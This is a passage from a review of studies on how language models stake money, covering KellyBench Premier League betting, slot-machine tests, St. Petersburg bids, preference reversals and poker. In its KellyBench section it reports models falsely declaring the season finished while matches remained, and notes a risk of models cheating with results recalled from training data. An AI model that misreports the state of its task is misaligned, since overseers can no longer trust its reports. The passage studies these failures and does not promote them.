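There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the true chance is 16.8%, and a model should switch when Bet B pays about 10.

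When asked directly for the chance of a prime, again without reasoning, all the models gave roughly the right answer, but their bets implied different chances. Claude Sonnet 4's choices implied a chance of about one in ten thousand, so it still preferred Bet B when that bet paid around half a cent and the other paid $50. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 bet as though primes were more common than they are. Claude probably picked the bet that wins more often and gave little weight to the payouts, since it is unlikely to have had two such different estimates of the same chance.

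The test covers one gamble and older models, and it did not allow the reasoning that would make the problem easy. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds a milder version of the same gap across several kinds of decision. Capable models' stated probabilities were good measures of what they believed, but models did not always act on those probabilities as the prompt instructed. Weaker models also changed how high a probability they required before acting when the wording changed. They often required a higher one when the prompt described the action as placing a bet, so these models may stake less than their own stated odds would justify.

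## Keeping to a staking rule over many bets

A player who has worked out the right fraction to stake still has to apply it to the current bankroll on every flip. The arithmetic is easy, but a single lapse can end the game if the player bets everything and loses.

The evidence on whether language models can keep to a staking rule comes from gambles such as football betting and slot machines, rather than from bets on a favourable coin. A model betting on football has to find its own edge and may not have one. Most of the slot machines that researchers have given to models offer no edge, so the right stake is zero.

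### A season of football bets

KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues released in April 2026, puts a model in charge of a bankroll for the whole 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of the season's 120 matchdays, the model sees the day's matches and the bookmakers' closing odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, and on whether the two teams will score more or fewer than 2.5 goals in total. It then learns the results and receives updated statistics. It must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

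The model starts with £220, which Grady and colleagues rescale to £100,000 when they report results. It also gets match results from 1993, player statistics from 2008, and a computer without internet access for writing forecasting code. A season takes 500 to 1,000 commands, known as tool calls, and costs about $2,000 with a model like GPT-5.4.

The reward for each matchday is the change in log-wealth:

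ln(bankroll after the matchday / bankroll before it).

Over the season, these changes add up to ln(final bankroll / starting bankroll), so Kelly betting maximises the expected reward. The task's stated goal is also long-term bankroll growth.

The models' training data extended past the end of the season, so it might have included some results. GPT-5.4 recalled, for example, that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City. To prevent cheating, Grady and colleagues told the models to follow a systematic strategy instead of intuition, and threatened to ban them and wipe out their bankrolls if they didn't. GPT-5.4 used its forecasting code instead of the results it recalled.

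Each of the five models in the main results played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Average number of bets | How it mostly set its stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | 4% to 8% of the bankroll |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | 15% to 25% of the Kelly stake |
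| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | 5% of the bankroll, quarter Kelly or full Kelly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | Flat stakes or fractional Kelly |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | Improvised flat stakes |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Averaging log-wealth, the benchmark's own reward, instead of money would give minus infinity for each of the three models with a ruined run. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is too small to rank them.

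Press accounts give different figures because they describe an earlier version of the study. In *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer*, Jacobs reports on eight models with three attempts each. Grady and colleagues later increased the number of runs and left out three models that had trouble finishing the season, including Grok 4.20.

### From the Kelly formula to the bet

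Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many then sized their bets differently. In nine of the 25 runs, the model used neither Kelly nor any other principled method when it placed its bets. In seven, it had written Kelly code but didn't call it when betting.

GPT-5.4 wrote about Kelly at length and then staked a simple percentage of its bankroll in every run. This method ignores the size of the edge on each bet but keeps an important feature of Kelly, which is that stakes shrink as the bankroll does. None of GPT-5.4's runs ended in ruin, but even its most profitable one was volatile. The model staked 8% at a time in that run, and ten losses in a row at that rate remove 57% of a bankroll. The run recovered through a bet of £8.64 on Arsenal against Aston Villa, at odds that returned ten times the stake.

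In Gemini 3.1 Pro's one profitable run, a bug made the code apply its fraction of the Kelly stake to a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll. A model that wins under this rule stakes a shrinking share of its money, so its winnings don't compound. Grady and colleagues call the flaw critical, though it can't have cost much, because the season ended with a profit of only a third.

The most extreme bet came from Kimi K2.5. The model had written a correct function for quarter Kelly, which calculates the Kelly stake from a probability and the odds, then divides it by four, so it can never stake more than 25% of the bankroll, even on a certain win. But Kimi never ran the script that should have supplied the probabilities. As its record of the season grew longer, it began to garble its commands and sent about fifty in a row that contained only stray punctuation. One malformed command then bet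 £251, or 98% of the remaining bankroll, on Burnley against Luton, and the run ended in bankruptcy.

Kimi was about 16% ahead before that bet. The stake was an accident, so it isn't evidence of risk-seeking. In another run, however, Kimi overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet. That looks deliberate, and a log-wealth player would never stake everything, even on a final bet.

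A Gemini run broke the rule just as clearly. The model lowered its threshold for betting until it accepted bets with an expected loss, by its own forecasts, of up to 10% of the stake. The Kelly stake on such a bet is zero, whatever the true odds, and this run also ended in bankruptcy. In a third bankrupt run, Gemini placed thirteen bets on the second matchday that together came to 38% of its bankroll. That averages less than 3% per bet, which would have been reasonable if each bet had a decent edge, but the model had set no minimum edge.

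Similar gaps appeared in the forecasts. In three documents written during one run, GLM-5 correctly attributed its losses to using a fixed 25% chance of a draw and giving too much weight to home advantage, but it changed neither. In eight runs, a model declared the season finished while matches remained. In one run, Kimi did so 39 times as its bankroll fell from £220 to £40.

Claude Opus 4.6 stuck to its rule most consistently, and its first matchday in one run shows how little that guarantees. Its forecasting code gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions. The bookmaker's odds returned eight times the stake, which implies a chance of at most 12.5%. With a net payout of 7 to 1, the Kelly fraction is

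(7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7 = 0.315,

and a quarter of that is 7.9% of the bankroll, or about £17. Claude bet exactly £17 on Burnley, plus £11 on a draw and on a low score, and lost all £28.

In several runs, Claude noticed that an edge on a promoted team was implausible but bet on it anyway, because it thought it should follow its systematic approach. Grady and colleagues count this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. The failure was partly due to the instructions, which threatened to wipe out the bankroll of any model that bet on intuition. But Claude could have written a rule for promoted teams. In the run that began with the Burnley bet, it did rebuild its model to rely on the bookmakers' odds, and it nearly broke even that season.

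### Losing without overbetting

A bookmaker's odds imply probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In KellyBench, they add up to about 105.3%, and the extra 5.3% is the bookmaker's margin. If a team has a 50% chance of winning, a winning £1 bet at such odds makes a profit of about 90 pence, but the team would need a 52.7% chance for the bet to break even on average. A bettor who forecasts as well as the market therefore loses about 5% of each stake on average.

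Small stakes can add up to a large loss over many bets. Claude placed 202 bets per season, many at its self-imposed minimum stakes of £2 to £5, roughly 1% to 2% of the starting bankroll. A bettor with no edge who stakes 1% to 2% that many times can expect to lose between 10% and 18% of the bankroll, and Claude lost 11%.

The Kelly stake is zero for a bettor with no edge. The rules of KellyBench don't quite allow a model to bet nothing, but one that bet a penny on each matchday could lose at most £1.20 of its £220, or 0.5%. Even that loss would be better than the average return of every model in the table. GPT-5.4 came close to this strategy in one run. It spent about 160 tool calls building and testing a forecasting model, found that the market's odds were slightly more accurate than its forecasts, and made penny bets on 60% of the matchdays.

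The accuracy of the forecasts also shows how much more the models would have lost with full Kelly staking. Grady and colleagues measure accuracy by log loss, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happens. On the bets they placed, GPT-5.4 and Claude had a log loss 0.016 higher than the market's. By the growth identity, that is roughly how much log-wealth a full Kelly bettor with the same forecasts would lose per bet. Such a bettor would lose more than 80% of the bankroll over GPT-5.4's 115 bets and more than 90% over Claude's 202. The two models kept most of their money because they staked far less than full Kelly. For GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi, log loss was between 0.054 and 0.080 higher than the market's.

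Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasts were the main cause of the losses and that poor risk management often made them worse. The figures support that ranking of the causes. An average loss of 8% or 11% can't show that a model overbets when it has an edge. The runs that ended with no money left are better evidence of a staking problem, because a bettor who keeps to a small fixed fraction of the bankroll does not lose everything in one season, however bad the forecasts are.

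Perhaps no one could have found an edge. A human with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week on the task and made 5.1%, from only 39 bets. The strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by that bettor's own probabilities. An AI researcher new to sports betting lost 4.3%.

### More reading, different software

Claude's average final bankroll fell when Grady and colleagues separately tried two changes meant to help it. In one, they gave it a research report and more than 30 academic papers on sports prediction and betting, including work on Kelly staking. In the other, they ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of their custom software. They tested each change in three runs. Claude read the report but not all of the papers. It used a well-known football model from 1997 more often, but its strategies scored no better on the experts' marking scheme.

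Grady and colleagues wrote that marking scheme with people who had worked at betting funds. It awards up to 52 points. One item gives no points for a strategy that doesn't use Kelly, one for full Kelly and two for fractional Kelly. Claude averaged 26.5% of the available points in the main experiment, the highest of the five models, while the human football modeller scored 73.1%.

When the experimenters showed Claude the scheme itself, its score rose to 55% and its average loss fell to 0.7%. An explicit list of what to do may work better than a library, as the book on bet sizing seemed to do in Bell and colleagues' market test. But three runs are too few to be confident, because Claude's ordinary runs ranged from a 45% loss to a 21% gain.

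### What a win or a loss should change

On a coin with known odds, a Kelly bettor stakes the same fraction after wins and losses. In football betting, though, a losing run may mean that the bettor's forecasts are wrong. One Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses, which is sensible when the edge is in doubt. Runs in which a model kept updating its strategy lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs in which it never did. Much of that difference may be due to the models themselves, since the runs that updated fully came from GPT-5.4 and Claude, the two strongest models.

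To isolate the reaction to wins and losses, an experimenter needs a game in which earlier results don't affect later ones, such as a slot machine with fixed odds.

### Slot machines that lose money

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* tested six small models from 2024 and 2025 on a machine that returned three times the stake with 30% probability. The expected return is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so a player loses ten cents per dollar bet on average, and the Kelly stake is zero. "Addiction" in the title refers to betting patterns that clinicians look for in problem gamblers, and the researchers do not claim that models crave anything.

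Each game began with $100, and after every round the model could bet again or stop. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its own stake, from $5 up to $100 or its balance. The researchers also varied the prompt by adding or leaving out five elements: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout, and the chance of winning.

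| Model | Bankrupt with $10 stakes | Bankrupt with own stakes | Average own stake | Average rounds, $10 stakes | Average rounds, own stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 9.0 | 28.5 |
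| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

The comparison is biased towards fixed stakes, because a player who bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten times to go through $100, and none of the models averaged ten rounds. So the researchers ran a fairer test with three of the models, setting the fixed stake equal to the maximum bet allowed when a model chose its own stake. At a limit of $70, for example, one group of games used $70 bets and the other allowed any bet up to $70. Averaged over the three models, bankruptcies were more common at every limit when the models chose their own stakes, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

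Larger bets did not cause the extra bankruptcies. With a $70 limit, Gemini bet $64.50 per round and went bankrupt in 20% of games when it could not choose the amount. When it could choose, it bet $47.90 per round and went bankrupt in 62% of games, but it played twice as many rounds. GPT-4o-mini never bet again after losing a $70 bet but always bet again after losing a smaller amount it had chosen. The prompts in this test included all five extra elements. With none of them, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any limit.

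An experiment on Llama separated the possible causes of bankruptcy. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the experimenters set each stake at $70, and in 5% when it picked one stake and had to keep it. When it could pick a new stake every round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, even though its average stake was lowest in that condition. After its first loss, Llama usually quit if it couldn't change the stake, but always bet again if it could.

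These experiments mainly measure whether a model stops when it should. When the coin is favourable, the model should keep betting, and only the size of its bets matters. A high bankruptcy rate in these experiments therefore doesn't predict overbetting on a favourable coin.

### Did the models chase their losses?

When the models could choose their stakes freely, they raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. Taken at face value, this is far from Kelly betting.

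However, the measure exaggerates the effect because the researchers count every decrease as zero before averaging. A player who bets 10% or 20% of the balance at random each round, regardless of results, would double the share a quarter of the time, halve it a quarter of the time, and otherwise keep it the same. With decreases counted as zero, that player's average rise would be 25% after both wins and losses. The models' 28% rise after wins could therefore be due to erratic betting alone.

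The rise after losses is harder to dismiss, but part of it is automatic because bets are measured as a share of the money left. A $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of $90, and the same measure gave a rise of 10% after losses even when all bets were $10. A minimum stake adds to the rise late in a losing game, because a player with $15 left must bet at least a third of it to continue. The rest of the rise suggests some loss chasing in these models.

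In their explanations, five of the six models also talked more often about winning back losses when they chose their own stakes. After four losses in a row, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that the losses suggested "a potential cold streak", although the rounds were independent.

Separately, in a second game, prompts that asked a model to set its own target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. The game offered three gambles, each of which lost 10% of the stake on average. One returned 1.8 times the stake half the time, and the riskiest returned nine times the stake one time in ten. In a strict count, models raised their stated target during play in 25% to 37% of the games that asked for one, so reaching a target often failed to end the game. This makes the targets different from a fixed need for a particular sum, which may be a good reason to take the riskiest gamble.

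### Knowing that the best bet is none

Most of these prompts did not give a model enough information to work out that it should stop, because only a quarter included both the payout and the chance of winning. Among prompts with the same number of added elements, the four models the researchers checked went bankrupt slightly less often when those two facts were included.

The researchers then told five of the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was the best choice. When the models could choose their own stakes, up to $70, this advice reduced Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero. The two GPT models had not gone bankrupt in this version even without the advice. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of its games, down from 82%.

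The gap between the staking rule and the model's actual bets is clearer in Llama 3.1 8B's games than in KellyBench, because Llama could follow the advice without making a forecast, writing code or estimating its edge. But Llama is a small model from 2024, and the other four models mostly followed the advice.

### Inside the two open models

Anyone can download Gemma and Llama and inspect the numbers they compute while they choose a bet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this internal activity into many simpler features, and tested whether the features predicted the bet. After they removed the influence of the balance and the round number, the features explained 17% of the variation in Gemma's stake fraction and 11% of the variation in Llama's. The features also explained 6% of the variation in how much Gemma's fraction rose after a loss, and 11% for Llama.

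A feature can predict large bets without causing them, so the researchers looked for a cause by changing the models' internal activity. They took the average difference in activity between rounds in which a model had bet boldly relative to its balance and rounds in which it had bet cautiously, then added that difference while the model was choosing a stake. Adding more of it led to larger stakes in both models. Removing the same component lowered the average stake by about 4 percentage points of the balance in Gemma and 5 in Llama.

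When the researchers added the pattern that best predicted stakes, the stakes didn't change. A developer could therefore use that pattern to watch for risky bets but would need a different one to reduce them. Neither pattern is specific to addiction, since any model that chooses its stakes has to represent the size of the bet, whether the gamble is good or bad.

### Personas and winning streaks

The tests on those small models did not show how a larger one would respond to streaks. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a full-sized model from 2025, on three machines that doubled the stake on a win. The chance of winning was 50% on one machine and 35% on another. On the third, it started at 40% and rose by five percentage points with each consecutive loss, up to 80%. The model was told none of this and could play up to 50 rounds, stopping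 at any point.

GPT-4.1 played as one of three people. The rich one had $10,000 and instructions to preserve wealth, the middle-income one had $500 and sought steady growth, and the poor one had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks. Each played 50 sessions on each machine.

The rich player placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions and usually stopped at once. On average, the middle-income player lasted 7.8 rounds and staked about 4.5% of its starting balance per bet, while the poor player lasted 37.4 rounds and staked about 13.5%. Dubedy interprets this as prospect theory, the psychological finding that people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. A simpler explanation is that the model followed its instructions to avoid unnecessary risk as one player and to take some risk as another. Because the goals and the balances changed together, we can't tell from this experiment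 which of them mattered.

After two or more wins in a row, the middle-income player bet about $30, compared with $25 after losses. Dubedy sees this 20% increase as consistent with the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a winning streak will continue. But a player who always stakes the same fraction of their balance would show nearly the same pattern without believing in streaks. Someone who starts with $500 and stakes 5% each time has $551 after two wins and bets $27.56. After two losses, the same player has $451 and bets $22.56, so the bet after wins is 22% larger. Telling the two explanations apart would require each stake as a share of the current balance, because the average bets in dollars fit both.

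On the third machine, ignoring streaks is a mistake. After three losses in a row, the chance of winning is 55% and the Kelly fraction is 10%. After eight, the chance is 80% and the fraction is 60%. A player who understood the machine would bet as little as possible until the third straight loss and then raise the stake after each further loss, which looks just like chasing losses.

GPT-4.1 showed little sign of working this out. It rated each machine's fairness from 0 to 100, giving the 35% machine an average of 54 and the changing machine 55. The poor player's bets also stayed much the same after wins and losses, and its risk rating barely changed over 50 rounds. Dubedy takes the steady risk rating as evidence that the model doesn't learn from results. This is weak evidence, because risk is different from the chance of winning, and that chance never changed on two of the three machines.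 Dubedy did not ask the model to keep a running count of wins, a step that helped newer models estimate a coin's bias.

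## Whether models hold a stable attitude to risk

A model that stakes 20% of its bankroll on the 60% coin may value money logarithmically, or it may be repeating a published answer. If the stake reflects a general attitude to risk, that attitude should also appear in gambles that look nothing like the coin game.

Most experiments that could show whether models hold a stable attitude to risk use one-off gambles. In a one-off gamble, gains and losses don't compound and there is no later bet to save money for, so a player can sensibly take whichever option has the higher expected value.

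### Choosing between two gambles

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three choices.

| Gamble A | Gamble B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each choice also came in a version with losses, such as an 80% chance of losing $5,000 against a sure loss of $3,500. The researchers varied the order of the two options and whether the model had to explain its answer. In most questions, they replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They asked each model 324 different questions, ten times apiece.

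The researchers compared the answers with those of a risk-neutral player. For three frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), the correlation with this player's choices was between 0.86 and 1. For four models that the researchers class as conversational (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and Claude Haiku 4.5), it was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to ignore expected value. The conversational models' choices didn't closely match people's either. The highest correlation between the two was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

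The conversational models often switched gambles when the two options changed places, and their choices between losses often failed to mirror their choices between gains, so it is hard to say they had a stable attitude to risk. The order of the options made almost no difference to the reasoning models' choices. Showing the models lists of past payoffs moved all seven away from risk-neutral choices, moderately for the reasoning models and dramatically for the conversational ones.

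The reasoning models' choices could be consistent with a Kelly answer on the coin, because a player with savings could choose by expected value here and still stake close to the Kelly fraction in a long coin game, without any change in attitude to risk. In the second pair, a player with no other money accepts the 80% gamble only if their relative risk aversion, γ, is below about 0.37, so a log-wealth player would refuse it. But a log-wealth player with $10,000 in the bank makes the same choice as a risk-neutral player in all three pairs, for gains and for losses. On the first of 300 uncapped flips of the 60% coin, the same player would stake only about a quarter of a $25 bankroll. To tell the two kinds of player apart, the researchers would have needed gambles that were larger relative to the player's savings, and a prompt that stated those savings.

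### The St. Petersburg game

In this puzzle, a player pays a fee and tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. The chance of finishing on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so each toss adds one dollar to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite, and a risk-neutral player would pay any price for a single game. People offer only small sums, which Daniel Bernoulli explained in the eighteenth century by proposing that people value wealth logarithmically. A player who does so would pay at most about $11 if they owned $1,000, and about $21 if they owned $1 million.

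*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly ran with reasoning switched off and had to answer with only a number. Twenty-six named a finite price at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did at a temperature of zero, with a median of $20.

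These bids look like those of a log-wealth player, but the prompt may have suggested them. It called for a specific number of dollars "(e.g., 10, 20, 100, etc.)", and the two medians are the first two examples.

The researchers also changed the game. The table gives the results at a temperature of 0.7.

| Version | Risk-neutral player's highest price | Models that bid at or near it |
|---|---|---|
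| One game, no limit on tosses | No limit | 2 of 28 |
| One game, at most 20 tosses | $21 | 26 of 28 |
| 100 games, with $10,000 to spend | $100 a game, the most the player can afford | 13 of 28 |
| One game, with $100 or $10,000 to spend | Everything the player has | 13 of 28 |

A limit of 20 tosses removes the largest prizes and adds nothing, so no one should pay more for the limited game than for the full one. Yet the median bid for the full game was $10, while nearly every model bid $21 for the limited game, so at least eleven models must have offered more for the worse game. No value of γ can explain this, nor can any other utility function in which more money is better. The models probably calculated the expected value of the limited game, but the full game's expected value is infinite, so there they may have bid the small sums that people usually name when discussing the puzzle.

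In the version with 100 games, the winnings add up but don't compound, because the fee stays the same. A hundred games usually pay less than $2,000, so someone who pays $100 for each, or $10,000 in total, will usually lose more than $8,000. For a risk-neutral player, the tiny chance of an enormous prize still justifies the fee. The thirteen models that bid $100 acted like a player who stakes everything on every flip, although most of the 28 models had bid cautiously on a single game.

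Stated wealth had a similar effect. A player maximizing expected log wealth would raise their bid from about $8 to $14 as their wealth rose from $100 to $10,000. Only five models raised their bids moderately, as Huang and colleagues expected people to do. Thirteen bid almost everything they had at both wealth levels, and the other ten changed their bids little or not at all.

In another test, Huang and colleagues told each model that it worked in Washington as an agricultural sorter, a nurse or an information systems manager, jobs with average pay of about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000. Only six models bid steadily more as the pay rose. The researchers count this as weak sensitivity to context, but it may not be a fault. If wealth equals a year's pay, a log-wealth player's bid rises by less than $3 from the sorter to the manager, and a model that answers in round numbers could easily give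 the same bid for all three. The researchers based their idea of a human response on earlier literature and did not give people the same prompts.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Someone who prefers one gamble to another should ask a higher price for it. But in the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, then ask a higher price for the unlikely one.

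In May 2026, an experimenter looked for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, using a preregistered design and 25,920 separate questions. Each of the 28 main pairs set a safer gamble against a riskier one with a larger prize. Many pairs were close in expected value. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 are both worth $8 on average. The model chose between the two gambles in one conversation and gave a selling price for each in two others. Because these were one-off gambles, winnings could not compound, and a risk-neutral player could reasonably choose either gamble when the averages were equal. But the player should not price the gamble it rejected above the one it chose.

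Let c be the share of choices that went to the safer gamble, and q the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble came out higher, with ties counted as half. The rate of inconsistency is then

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, and the two are independent, its choice and pricing will favor different gambles 59% of the time (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35).

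With the main wording, the mismatch rate averaged 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. The first figure is close to the 50% expected from a model that chose and priced at random, but one kind of mismatch was more common than the other, whereas random answers would produce both equally often.

| Reasoning setting | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Total |
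|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% |
| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% |

All four models became more consistent with more reasoning, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The experimenter also included eight pairs in which one gamble was clearly better, and the models seldom contradicted themselves on those. So they could compare gambles well enough, and had trouble mainly when one gamble had the higher probability and the other had the larger prize.

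One explanation is that making a choice draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price, which is in dollars, draws attention to the size of the prize. Whatever the cause, these models would look more cautious if γ were inferred from their choices than if it were inferred from their prices. The coin game could have the same problem. A model might appear to have one attitude to risk when asked to name a stake and another when asked whether it would rather bet $5 or $15. No one seems to have compared the two formats on a favourable coin.

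### Do newer models become more rational?

The improvement with reasoning suggests that stronger models might have more consistent preferences, but *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in an older group of models. It tested twelve models on 16 questions from psychology experiments, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as how much to conclude from a small sample.

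One preference question comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first version, a player receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the player receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the player is choosing between a total of $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Nothing compounds, and a risk-neutral player has no reason to favour either option. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and the gamble in the second, although a player who cared only about final wealth would choose the same way in both.

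Larger or newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions and more rational answers to the belief questions. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two of the ten belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly right on all ten. If the pattern held in a coin game, newer models would estimate the odds better without necessarily choosing a better stake.

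This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who found that the strongest models they tested were the least like people. The most likely reason is that the two studies tested different models. Bini and colleagues began their study in 2023, and their most advanced models were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus generation, before developers trained models to reason at length. The trend they found describes how conversational models changed as they grew, and it would be a mistake to extend it to current reasoning models.

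### Stable styles at the poker table

Better evidence that models differ in a lasting way comes from poker, where players make many linked bets instead of one. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. Each setting had 30 sessions of 100 hands. They recorded how often a model chose to put chips into a hand and how often it raised early.

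GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands when it played against copies of itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4-Pro entered about 18% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. These differences were larger than the variation from session to session. Against other models, four of the six kept roughly the same style, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious.

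The researchers then increased the compulsory bet from 10 chips to up to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Claude, MiMo and DeepSeek entered and raised noticeably less often. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back its raises, and Gemini hardly changed.

A steady style of play doesn't imply a steady γ, because the players don't know their odds. A model that overrates its cards will enter as many hands as one that enjoys risk. Playing against copies of themselves, GPT-5.4 won 40% of the hands it entered and Gemini won 81%, which could reflect different standards for a good hand as easily as different attitudes to risk. A larger compulsory bet also changes the best strategy for every player, including a risk-neutral one. Rong and colleagues do show that the differences between models are not random, and that one model's response to higher stakes is a poor guide to another's.

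### What models may learn from text

A model's attitude to risk may come partly from its training text. Explanations of the Kelly criterion usually involve coins, cards or investments, so a coin problem is likely to prompt a model to use the formula, while a story about a career may prompt very different advice. This would explain how the models that Bell and colleagues tested could cite Kelly on the coin and then bet many times their wealth on the stock market.

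*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the wording matters. Payne gave five models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, several scenarios, each with a choice between options designed to have different risks but the same expected value. These were again one-off decisions, with no winnings or losses to compound, so a risk-neutral player would have been indifferent.

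In a story about a championship match, the models almost never took the riskiest option when the score was level (0.8% of answers), but took it 86% of the time when their team was behind. In a story about changing careers, they were instead more likely to play safe when the story emphasised losses. In a story about a business merger, no model chose the riskiest option. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, their choices no longer differed between gains and losses.

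Payne concludes that models pick up human attitudes to risk along with the language. That is plausible, but his stories also change what the player needs. In the losing version of the championship story, the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left. The coach should take large risks, because a narrower loss is no better. The models may have inferred a sensible goal from the story, as in Demski's example of the bus fare.

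### What later training may add

After learning from text, a conversational model usually goes through instruction tuning, which trains it to answer requests helpfully. Developers may also reward the answers that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bini and colleagues suspect that this method made the preferences of larger models more like those of humans, but they did not test this conjecture.

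Huang and colleagues used the St. Petersburg game and its variants to compare three pairs of Qwen models before and after instruction tuning. In 48 comparisons at a temperature of zero, the tuned model bid less in 25, the same in 18 and more in 5. After tuning, the models bid the mathematical maximum in 8 of 42 cases, down from 17. But tuning seldom led the models to adjust their bids as people would, and in 30 of the 42 cases the overall pattern of response didn't change. Instruction tuning seems to have made these models more cautious without giving them a consistent reason for caution. The study covered only three pairs from one family, so the result may not hold for other models.

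Training in mathematical reasoning appears to make more difference. Ge and colleagues compared open models of the same family and size that differed in their later training. When the odds were stated, the conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B chose almost at random for losses, while the mathematical version closely followed expected value. Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed the same contrast between their conversational and reasoning versions.

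It is less clear whether the training changed these models' preferences or only taught them to do the calculation. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation often made their choices less rational than asking for a one-sentence explanation. However, the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could choose a letter before calculating anything. Ge and colleagues did not test asking for the explanation before the letter.

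They did examine Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at three stages of its later training. The model first imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally receives rewards for answers that a program can check. When the prompts stated the odds, the reasoning versions' choices were already almost perfectly consistent after the first stage, and the later stages added little. Learning from better and worse answers also hardly changed the conversational version, which is some evidence against the conjecture about human feedback.

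When gambles were presented as lists of past payoffs, however, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version became far more decisive in the second stage. Imitation may therefore be enough to teach a model to compare stated gambles, but not gambles it knows only from their results.

### Reinforcement learning on expected money

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts itself to earn more. The aim is usually to maximize the expected total reward. If the reward is money, the player who stakes everything on every flip has the same aim.

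In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger with a favourable game that does compound. A learning agent, a much simpler program than a language model, starts with 100 units of money and decides what share F to invest in each toss of Peters and Gell-Mann's fair coin, which adds 50% on heads and takes away 40% on tails. Investing everything gives the highest expected wealth, but the growth rate is

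½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F),

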